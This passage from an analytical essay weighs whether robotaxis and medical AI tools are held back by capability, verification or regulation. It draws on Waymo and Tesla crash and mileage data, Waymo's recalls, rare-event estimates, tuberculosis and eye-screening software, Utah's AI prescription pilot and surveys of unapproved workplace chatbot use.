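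In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the rate of 1.27 in the IIHS study. The reporting adjustment explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from where people were driving. Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. The IIHS study used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. Its benchmark is therefore probably too low for San Francisco, which may be why Waymo's advantage looked smallest there. Even so, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco by the IIHS figures, though this estimate is based on only five crashes.

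No human benchmark fully matches Waymo's driving conditions. Both comparisons exclude freeways, and Waymo's cities get little snow. In the IIHS study, about half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Crashes on slow streets tend to be less severe, which may make Waymo's injury figures look better. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes, and late-night driving is riskier. Nobody publishes human mileage by hour of day or speed limit, so researchers can't correct for either.

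Empty cars can also lower Waymo's injury count, because they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty, and 81% of their crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for the occupied Waymos. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that it has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates in any vehicle. This is a good answer, because an effect that came mainly from empty seats would not appear in the airbag figures.

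The choice of which crashes to count can also favour Waymo. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records also leave out vehicles that were not hit. In October 2025 a Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet off the road. The contact rule excludes this crash, although Understanding AI treats it as one of Waymo's clearest mistakes. The rule also leaves out human drivers who cause crashes without being hit, but it could hide a danger that is more common with robotaxis than with human drivers.

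Mismatched units can instead make robotaxis look too dangerous. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company's figures count its own vehicles, so comparing them with the 1.9 rather than the 3.3 would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

The most basic objection is that average human driving is a low standard, since it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower crash rate than the human average does not make a car "safe". Waymo answers that comparing its cars with the average shows the effect of replacing the driving people actually do, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Studies of insurance claims have compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars,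 a stricter benchmark, and still found large reductions in claims. The disagreement is partly about how safe the cars need to be, which crash data can't determine.

The benchmark also changes over time. U.S. traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer. Waymo's software changes too, and the company's totals combine miles driven by old and new versions. Separating the versions would show whether the latest one is safer, but there would be fewer miles for each, which would reduce statistical power.

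Waymo itself made several of these choices. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, explains the methods. Over 56.7 million miles, it found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark. The IIHS study used a different method and a less favourable benchmark and still found a large advantage. But it also relied on Waymo for mileage data, because no federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage.

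### Tesla and other companies with less evidence

Tesla's cars had driven only 380,000 unsupervised miles in total by late July 2026, according to Electrek. At the human rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have had about 1.5 police-reportable crashes over that distance. A fleet with the same crash rate would have a 21% chance of having none, so even a record with no crashes would be weak evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers. Tesla would need about 740,000 miles without a reportable crash to show that with 95% confidence. Its cars have driven fewer unsupervised miles than Waymo's uninformative result in Austin was based on.

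Tesla's customers drive far more miles while supervising its software, but those miles can't be used to prove that the software is safe on its own because, as in MASAI, the results reflect the human and the software together.

Outsiders need crash data as well as mileage to judge whether a driverless service is safe. The Chinese service Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, but the Chinese government does not publish crash data, so outsiders can't check whether Apollo Go is as safe as Waymo.

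### How much "not proven safer" should count

If capability is the limit, driverless cars should crash at least as often as human drivers on the streets where the cars already operate, and their crash rate should rise as they enter new cities. If deployment is the limit, they should crash much less often than human drivers while permits, costs or public opposition keep them off the roads.

Waymo's record is consistent with a capable system on ordinary streets in the cities it serves. The IIHS result is perhaps ten times as likely if the cars drive there at least as safely as the average person as if they don't, which would reduce the probability of a capability limit from 50% to 9%. The ratio would be much larger if chance were the only possible source of error, but a mistake in the benchmark or the mileage could affect every crash in the comparison. The result provides little evidence about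 driving in snow or on freeways, or about why Waymo does not yet operate in most cities.

Opponents are right that nobody has proved that driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. How much this should count against the cars depends on how likely a safe fleet would be to lack such proof. After 50 million miles, no fleet could pass Kalra and Paddock's test, so the lack of proof is not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). After 275 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would fail the test 95% of the time, and one with 20% fewer deaths would fail 91% of the time, so a failure would barely change the odds between them. Even a fleet with 80% fewer deaths would fail 45% of the time, so a failure would raise the probability of a capability limit from 50% to only 68%. Waymo is therefore verification-limited on deaths. Tesla does not yet have enough unsupervised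 miles to show that its cars are safer even on ordinary crashes.

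## School buses, power cuts and other rare events

Waymo's low crash rate is an average that mostly reflects common situations. Suppose its cars crashed every time they met one kind of event that arises once per 10 million miles. That would add only 0.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about four for human drivers in the same cities, so the average would barely change. But driving has a *long tail* of many kinds of event that are each rare but together common. A car that fails in many of them isn't ready to drive everywhere, even if its average crash rate is low.

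### How often something new turns up

Imagine 10,000 kinds of rare event, each arising once per 10 million miles. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) Together they arise once per 1,000 miles. If they occur independently, the share of kinds that a company has never met after *m* miles is:

share of kinds unseen = e^(−*m* / 10,000,000)

After 10 million test miles, 37% of the rare events the cars meet next will be of a new kind, or about one every 2,700 miles.

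| Test miles | Rare events met | Kinds met exactly once | Kinds never met | Miles until the next new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | 3,679 | 3,679 | 2,700 |
| 30 million | 30,000 | 1,494 | 498 | 20,000 |
| 50 million | 50,000 | 337 | 67 | 148,000 |

In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, a fleet that had just completed 10 million test miles would encounter about 670 new kinds of event in its first week.

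The example is optimistic because every kind of rare event in it is equally common. Suppose half of the rare events come from 5,000 kinds like those above, and the other half from 500,000 kinds that each occur once per billion miles. The cars would still meet a rare event every 1,000 miles. But after 50 million test miles, they would meet a new kind about every 2,100 miles instead of every 148,000.

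### Estimating the unseen part from logs

A company can't count the kinds of event it has never met, but it can count those it has met exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses that count:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds met exactly once / all events met

This correctly gives 37% (3,679 / 10,000) for the first row of the table and 0.7% (337 / 50,000) for the last. The estimate works because a log full of one-off events implies that many similar ones are still to come. It needs no assumption about how many kinds of event exist or how common each one is.

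The estimate's main weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as a kind of event. Engineers will find few one-off events if they file every stopped school bus under one heading, and many if they separate buses by lane, lighting and road width. The estimate also assumes that the next miles resemble the last ones, so engineers can't use a log from San Francisco to estimate how much will be new in Atlanta. The log also has to include every event the cars met, even those they handled well.

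Waymo's recalls illustrate the last point. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June 2026 recall over closed freeways as the company's sixth, after others involving towed vehicles, poles, gates, school buses and flooded roads. In November Waymo issued a recall over police hand signals and another over closed freeways. Of the seven kinds of problem in these eight recalls, six appear only once, so the formula gives a 75% chance that the next recall will be for something new. That is probably too high, because a problem that is fixed successfully doesn't return and so stays in the count as a one-off.

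### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop and stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the arm was still out.

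Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The first known case occurred on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. The old software had not behaved this way, so an update can make vehicles mishandle a kind of event that the company thought it had dealt with. Miles driven on an earlier version are therefore weaker evidence about the current one.

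The update did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, reports that the car then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The worker made the error, but the software had needed human help with flashing red lights in clear daylight.

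In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. Schools were open for about two months between the faulty software's wide release and the fix, and for about nine months afterwards. If the update had changed nothing, we would expect roughly four-fifths of the incidents to have come after it, and more if the fleet was growing. Since "most" could mean four-fifths or considerably less, the report shows that the violations continued, but not that they continued at the same rate.

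Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That suggests some improvement, though schools close for the summer and some violations, such as the September case, don't lead to a citation.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation left about 130,000 customers in San Francisco without electricity. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service that evening.

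Waymo explained a few days later that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars that each need one minute of help per hour, about 17 remote workers are busy on average, and the company might employ 25. If an outage makes every car ask for a minute of help every five minutes, the fleet needs 200 workers. With 25, the backlog grows by 10,500 requests an hour. A plan for remote help that assumes cars need help independently will fail when one cause affects all of them.

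Waymo said it would give the software information about outages so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively, without waiting for a person. Ordinary driving can't test that change, because only a large outage produces so many requests for human help at once.

### Closed freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* (Knutsson, 2026). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) states that on 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and that five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about planned closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the report, their software had failed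 to recognise the construction zone or had prioritised avoiding another hazard.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

The problem came back within months of the June fix. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the next recall notice, reports that Waymos entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November, and within days three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates what seem to be the same three entries to 5 November, which would be before that update.

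KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reported that California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every market. Its new recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes and was still developing a remedy.

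Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on two days. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but every Waymo on the same software version shares the same weakness, so car after car can misread the same closure. The 13 entries may therefore amount to only three or four independent failures, too few to estimate their rate precisely. The shared weakness can also put several cars among road workers on the same night.

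### Radiology's Last Exam

Radiology also has rare diseases and unusual images, and CRASH Lab's Radiology's Last Exam consists entirely of such cases. The first version had 50 X-ray, CT and MRI cases, each with a single diagnosis to identify from the images. In September 2025 the best model, GPT-5, got 30% right. Gemini 3.0 Pro later reached 51%, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for radiologists. With only 50 cases, Gemini's score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so its lead over the trainees could be luck, but the radiologists' lead over Gemini probably isn't. On the 2026 version, the best model still scored below the radiologists.

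An average over ordinary scans would hide such a gap. Suppose hard cases make up 2% of a hospital's work. Radiologists get 95% of routine scans and 83% of hard ones right, while a model gets 96% of routine scans and 51% of hard ones right. Overall, the model is right 95.1% of the time and the radiologists 94.8%. A hospital that compared only the totals would choose the model and then get almost three times as many hard cases wrong.

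### Why the gap can look like slow adoption

A driverless service that opens one city at a time is partly waiting for permits, depots and vehicles. But the company can also limit where and when the cars drive to avoid events its software handles badly, and from outside those limits look like cautious business decisions.

Waymo has used such limits several times. When its cars were found to be at risk of driving into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a fix, according to NHTSA. Schools in Austin asked the company to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. Before the November pause, Waymo offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A map of the service would not show the reasons for these limits.

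Each new city also brings some kinds of events that earlier test miles didn't cover. The company in the table with 50 million miles meets a new kind of event every 148,000 miles. If 5% of the rare events in its next city are of local kinds it has never met, it will meet a new kind about every 18,000 miles there, eight times as often. That is a good reason to start with a few cars in a small area, and such a slow start would reflect a capability limit even if the city had granted every permit on the first day.

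The freeway pauses are easier to interpret. In May, Waymo paused freeway driving even though it had permission and passengers wanted freeway rides. In November, it paused freeway driving in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California's order did not apply. Fear of bad publicity may have contributed, but that publicity was about cars driving into construction zones.

### Human failures and safe stops

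People handle rare events badly too. Six vehicles passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January. Five had human drivers, and four of those passed while the Waymo was waiting. If a system only has to perform as well as the humans it replaces, we can conclude little from its failures unless we compare them with human failures.

People also start driving without having met most kinds of event. Someone who drives 650,000 miles in a lifetime would meet only about 630 of the 10,000 kinds in the example. People cope because they can usually work out what to do the first time. A driverless car might too, and then the danger would be much smaller than the number of unseen kinds suggests. If it handled 99% of new kinds properly, the fleet with 10 million test miles would mishandle one about every 270,000 miles. Human drivers have police-reported crashes about that often, and most mishandled events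 would not end in a crash.

A car may not need to work out what to do in a rare event, provided it stops safely and waits for help. After 50 million test miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would meet about 13 new kinds of rare event a week, few enough for a small team to handle. A hospital could also pass a scan to a radiologist whenever the AI's output is "don't know".

This is a good argument, but stopping is safe only under certain conditions. The car has to notice that something is wrong, and on the freeways Waymo's cars often didn't. It has to stay stopped until the danger has passed, which they failed to do for school buses. And the rest of the fleet must not stop at the same time, as it did in the power cut. A stopped car on a freeway can also cause a crash, as the one near the Golden Gate Bridge did. Until the cars meet these conditions, being able to stop doesn't make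 up for what the software can't do.

### Logs and tests that would decide

Austin's school buses could provide the fairest comparison between Waymos and human drivers. Their cameras record vehicles that pass an extended stop arm. If the district also counted the vehicles that stopped, it could calculate the share of encounters in which each group passes illegally, which is a much better measure than citations per mile. About 300 Waymo encounters in a row without a violation would show with 95% confidence that Waymos pass illegally less than 1% of the time.

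For rare events as a whole, Waymo could publish the Good–Turing estimate for each city and software version, using categories an outsider fixed in advance. It would also need to report whether the cars drove on correctly, stopped safely, needed help or did something dangerous the first time they met each kind of event. A regulator could add staged events the company hadn't seen before, such as an unusual lane closure on a test track. Fleets also learn from the events they meet, so the trend in these figures would matter as much as their level.

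If capability is the limit, failures should return after fixes, and the company should avoid certain roads or weather even where it has permission to drive. If deployment is the limit, the cars should handle most new events properly or stop safely the first time, while permits, money or public opposition set the pace of expansion. Repeated freeway failures after a recall, and pauses that no regulator had ordered, are perhaps four times as likely if the software can't yet handle freeway closures, which raises the probability of a capability limit from 50% to 80%. The school-bus record is weaker evidence, at about 1.5 to 1, and raises it from 50% to only 60%, because nobody has published how often human drivers pass a bus in the same places. The power cut barely changes the probability, since more remote staff might have prevented most of the backlog.

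## Tuberculosis screening, eye screening and driving where AI may act alone

Rules on AI differ from place to place, so it is possible to test whether they are holding AI back. If they are, AI should spread wherever the rules are loose or a system has already satisfied them. If a firm or clinic has permission to let AI act alone and still keeps a human on the job, something else must be holding AI back. Waymo's freeway pauses outside California were a small example of this.

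### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Doctors use chest X-rays to look for tuberculosis, but many health services lack people trained to read them. In a 2021 recommendation, the World Health Organization (WHO) said that software may read these X-rays "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation covers both screening, which looks for disease in people who have not sought care, and triage, which decides which patients at a clinic need further tests. WHO made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

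WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains how its expert panel reached this view. The panel considered independent evaluations of the three products that had a European safety mark by January 2020, without knowing which product was which. WHO accepted only evaluations whose X-rays the developers could not have used for training. The evaluations checked the products' readings against laboratory tests for the bacteria, not against doctors' agreement about an image. They therefore avoided two common faults of radiology test sets, although they were still retrospective.

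Each program gives an X-ray a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a patient gets a laboratory test. For the panel, the evaluators set each program's threshold to catch 90% of tuberculosis cases, then compared its specificity with that of human readers. The panel could not combine the results into one figure for methodological reasons. But the specificity ranges for software and humans overlapped heavily, and the panel concluded that they differed little.

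The best threshold depends on how common the disease is. WHO puts prevalence at 10% to 20% in triage and below 5% in screening. The table applies illustrative values for prevalence and accuracy to 1,000 people.

| Use | Sensitivity / specificity | People with tuberculosis | Cases flagged | Healthy people flagged | Laboratory tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 90% / 70% | 150 | 135 | 255 | 3 |
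| Screening | 90% / 70% | 10 | 9 | 297 | 34 |
| Screening, higher threshold | 80% / 90% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 13 |

A health service that can afford 13 tests per case but not 34 would choose the higher threshold and miss one more patient in every 1,000 people screened. Scott notes in *Clinical evaluation of computer aided* (2025) that the right threshold for screening whole communities was still unclear four years after WHO's decision. So a health service with permission and accurate software may still have to find out which threshold suits its own population, which is a small verification limit.

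The market for this software has grown since 2021. WHO approved six products in June 2025, and by then many new brands had joined newer versions of the original three, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). This suggests that developers found or expected buyers, but the number of products is much weaker evidence of use than the number of patients.

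WHO's approach also made it easier for better software to replace old versions, because the recommendation applies to any product that does at least as well in outside tests as the three the panel reviewed. In the United States, by contrast, a retrained model needs new approval.

A tuberculosis program answers one question about one kind of image, and a laboratory test can correct its false alarms, so its use doesn't show that only rules stop software from reading every other kind of scan. WHO's panel listed the inability to detect other lung diseases as a drawback of replacing human readers. A radiologist reading the same image is also expected to notice a tumour or a broken rib. The WHO recommendation excludes children under 15 and X-rays taken from the side.

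Existing programs, even combined, cover only part of a radiologist's work. Works in Progress reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of radiology models but only a minority of the scans done in the United States. Few products exist for ultrasound, partly because operators take images from many angles with no standard view. Success with tuberculosis is therefore good evidence about other narrow tasks with a cheap follow-up test, but poor evidence about the rest of radiology.

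### Eye screening for diabetes

Diabetes can damage the retina, which is called diabetic retinopathy. IDx-DR, which looks for this damage in photographs, is one of the few programs the FDA allows to work without a doctor reading the image. Makers of tools that assist a doctor only have to show that their tools match products already on the market. According to Works in Progress, makers of tools that work alone must also show that their tools reject any image that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or is otherwise one they can't reliably read.

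IDx-DR may therefore act alone only if the patient is an adult with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and the clinic takes two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the images, the program must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

These conditions can matter as much as accuracy. Suppose a patient needs two usable photographs, and each has a 10% chance of being unusable, independently of the other. Then 19% of patients get no result. If a dim room or an untrained photographer raises the chance to 20%, the share rises to 36%, and the clinic has to send those patients to the specialist whose time it hoped to save. A clinic would need to know how many of its own photographs will be usable, as well as how accurately the program reads a good one.

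When Google studied its eye-screening software in Thai clinics, poor images and poor internet connections got in the way. Software that can't read the photographs a clinic normally takes is limited by capability. A slow connection is an integration problem, and so a deployment limit, because the same software would work with a better connection or on a local computer. Better cameras or lighting might also solve the image problem, but until a clinic has them, its patients gain little from the software's accuracy on clear photographs.

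If a program may legally work alone but few clinics use it, something other than the law is stopping the rest. Suppose an observer had put the probability that the main obstacle was rules at 40%, cost or workflow at 30%, and capability at 30%. Ruling out the first raises the other two to 50% each, but the observer still can't tell whether the program fails on too many patients or merely costs too much. For IDx-DR, liability is also a less likely obstacle than usual, because its maker promises to cover certain damages.

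The FDA has cleared hundreds of software tools that assist radiologists, so hospitals are free to use them, but the results have been mixed. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which just 19% of those who had begun piloting or using it in radiology reported a high degree of success. Regulation can't explain why most of these users weren't more successful. The tools may have been inaccurate, or accurate but too awkward to fit into a day's work.

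### Tesla's safety monitors in Texas

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee, called a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat of each car. Texas did not require a monitor. The state had long let companies run driverless cars with few hurdles, according to TeslaMagz (2026), and Waymo was already charging for driverless rides in Austin.

Tesla also had strong reasons to remove the monitors quickly. Its car sales were falling, and Elon Musk had said repeatedly that unsupervised rides would begin before the end of 2025. They began on 22 January 2026, seven months after the launch, and Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4% that day. Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that only "a few" cars ran without monitors at first. Musk had called unsupervised driving "pretty much solved" a month earlier,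 according to Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*. Electrek, which is openly sceptical of Tesla, also cites video of the unmonitored cars being closely followed by other Teslas with monitors inside, so at least some of the monitors had moved to another car.

California's rules are stricter than those in Texas. Tesla started a taxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2025, but by January 2026 it had not applied for a permit to test cars there without safety drivers, so a refusal by the regulator can't be what held it back. Tesla might have expected a refusal, but that would not explain why it kept monitors in Texas.

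Tesla mostly attributed the limit on its expansion to a lack of proof. In its *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) for the first quarter, Musk named "rigorous validation" as the limiting factor. An investor asked why Tesla did not put thousands of cars on the road to speed up validation. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its driving software, replied that Tesla was enlarging its test fleet but was also working to stop cars from getting stuck, blocking junctions or dropping passengers in slightly the wrong place, which are shortcomings of the software. Musk also admitted that Tesla's older onboard computer, which the company once thought would be enough, could never drive unsupervised because it has only an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor. Cars with that computer are therefore held back by capability, regardless of state rules.

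Musk gave a different reason on Tesla's second-quarter call (2026). If a robotaxi injured even one person, Musk said, it would make headlines worldwide and regulators would "immediately clamp down". By this reasoning, Tesla could easily lose its permission to operate in Texas, so its cars had to be far safer than the average driver and far safer than the law required. If the software was already as safe as a human driver, that extra requirement would be a deployment limit. The argument has some force, since Cruise lost its California permit after one crash. But Waymo faced the same risk in the same city and ran without monitors, so fear of a backlash can't be the whole explanation unless Tesla had less confidence in its cars.

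By July 2026 Tesla's paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, only 380,000 of them without a monitor in the car, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Tesla's Austin robotaxis stopped carrying monitors the next month, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. It reports that a volunteer project, Robotaxi Tracker, logged 170 rides there over two weeks, in 54 cars, and none had a monitor. The rides were not a random sample, because the tracker relies mainly on users who log their own trips. If they had been, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of all Austin rides had a monitor. The tracker's creator had also spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team, but riders' posts on social media support the finding.

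Monitors therefore stayed in at least some Austin cars for more than a year, while the state's rules became slightly stricter. From 28 May 2026, companies carrying passengers or goods in driverless vehicles needed state authorisation, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026). Tesla obtained it by certifying its own system. If rules had been the obstacle, the monitors should have left when the rules loosened. They left after several software updates and a year of testing, which fits a capability or verification limit much better than a regulatory one.

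Their removal shows that Tesla had become willing to run cars with nobody on board to intervene, but the cars may still have needed human help. Tesla does not disclose how often remote staff help or how many cars each of them watches. That August a passenger filmed a car in Austin hesitating at a row of plastic posts and then driving through them. Street View images show that the posts had been there since at least February 2024. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether a remote worker approved the manoeuvre.

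The service grew quickly once the monitors were gone. Tesla's cars had driven nearly two million miles without a monitor by the end of September, according to Su Yang (2026) in a Tencent report on Tesla's third quarter. That is enough for their crash record to start to be informative. By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its purpose-built robotaxi, in Texas, and riders had logged 518 of them, according to Hale (2026) in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. We would expect rapid growth after a long wait if the company had been waiting for its own software and tests.

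Rules do hold Tesla back in Nevada. The state granted it permission for just 10 vehicles after it requested 5,000, The Next Web reports. Whether a company lacks proof or permits can therefore vary by state.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The pilot covers 192 drugs. Utah deliberately removed a legal obstacle for this one company and task. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract on safety and privacy.

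Physicians still check the AI's output for the first 250 patients, according to a summary of the article from Stanford Law School. Five months of results came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The physicians therefore disagreed with a proposed renewal in about 6.5% of all cases.

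Whether that is good enough depends on how often two doctors would disagree about the same request, which the figures don't show. The sample is also small. If it had included all 250 patients, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, so the true agreement rate could be from about 86% to 94%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

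The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the office running the pilot, also considered whether to require that the AI have access to a patient's existing health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the benefits of access with the information that American clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is sensible because requiring more of the AI than of a doctor would raise the required performance above the human level.

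Utah permitted the pilot, but the clinicians in charge of medical licensing there say it blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). A company deciding whether to build a business on such a permit has to consider that it may not last, so slow growth in Utah would not prove that the software is inadequate.

### How permissive settings differ from strict ones

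Authorities tend to let AI act alone on easier tasks first. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) describes a pilot that excludes high-risk drugs and passes uncertain cases to a clinician. IDx-DR can reject a poor photograph. Tesla often limited its service to outlying areas of cities. If AI does well under these conditions and then stalls on harder tasks, an observer may blame the stricter rules on those tasks when the actual cause is the difficulty of the tasks.

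WHO's panel noted that in many places general practitioners with no radiology training read chest X-rays, so published comparisons with better readers may understate how much the software helps. A hypothetical program that reads 85% of X-rays correctly would be an improvement in a clinic whose staff get 75% right, but a step backwards in a hospital whose radiologists get 92% right. In the hospital, the program would be held back by capability, so even if the hospital also had stricter rules, relaxing them would not make the program worth using.

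Harm may be harder to see where rules are loose. Tesla told investors it had had "zero notable incidents" without defining "notable", and it publishes no regular data on its fleet. A missed case of tuberculosis may be found months later at a different clinic, if at all. The spread of AI in such places could mean that it works, or that nobody is counting its failures. American radiologists used the first mammography software for years before large studies showed how little it helped.

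Companies also choose where to operate, and one whose system isn't ready for a demanding regulator has good reason to start where regulators don't require proof. So finding more AI in permissive places doesn't show that the same systems would succeed in strict ones if the rules changed. A comparison is more convincing when the same software does the same task in both kinds of place, or when one place changes its rules while everything else stays the same.

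### What unused permission reveals

If deployment is the limit, we would expect the use of AI to spread soon after it is allowed to act alone, with good results and no return to human checking. If capability is the limit, we would expect firms either not to use the permission or to use it only with monitors, exclusions and referrals, which they would remove as the software improved.

WHO has accepted software that reads X-rays for tuberculosis. It was perhaps four times as likely to do so if the best programs can match the available readers at this task as if they can't. That would lower the probability that capability is the limit on this task from 50% to 20%, but it should hardly change anyone's view of radiology in general.

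Tesla's use of monitors is stronger evidence than most cases where permission to let AI act alone goes unused, because the company had so much to gain from removing them. Tesla was perhaps six times as likely to keep them for seven months if the software was not yet good enough, or not yet proven, as if it was ready and Tesla knew it. Starting from even odds, that gives an 86% chance that the software was not good enough or not proven, but it does not show whether the limit was capability or verification. The removal of the monitors in 2026 needs a separate estimate because it involved later software. A ready system would make removal likely, but so would pressure from investors, and remote staff may be doing some of the monitors' work. A ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of readiness seems reasonable, which moves even odds to a 67% chance that the later software was ready. Utah's early results barely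 shift the odds, since a doctor was still checking the AI's work.

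## Chatbots used at work and for health without official approval

Many office workers use chatbots that their employers have not approved, whereas Tesla kept safety monitors in its Texas cars for months after the state would have let it remove them. Someone who risks a reprimand to use a chatbot, or pays for it personally, acts as if it helps. Economists call this kind of evidence, in which people's choices indicate what they value, *revealed preference*. In one respect it is better evidence than the spread of early mammography software, because Medicare paid doctors to use that software and nobody pays employees to use unapproved chatbots. But it shows only that the tool seems worthwhile to the person using it, who may be wrong or may be checking everything the chatbot writes.

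### How many employees do it

Estimates of the share of employees who use AI at work without approval run from about a fifth to three-quarters. The lowest comes from the computer maker Lenovo, in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. The highest comes from the careers site Resume Now, in HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. Surveys by the security firm BlackFog (cited by Gupta), the news site Cybernews (described by MarketingProfs) and Microsoft (in its *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*) fall in between.

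| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, in Help Net Security | 6,000 employees of large organisations worldwide | Using AI outside the IT department's control | 20% to 33% |
| BlackFog, in Gupta | 2,000 UK and US staff at organisations with over 500 people | Using AI tools the employer had not sanctioned | 49% |
| Cybernews, in MarketingProfs | 1,003 employed US adults | Using AI tools the employer had not approved | 59% |
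| Microsoft | UK employees | Ever using unapproved consumer AI at work | 71% |
| Resume Now, in HRD | 1,020 employees | Using personally sourced AI tools for work | 76% |

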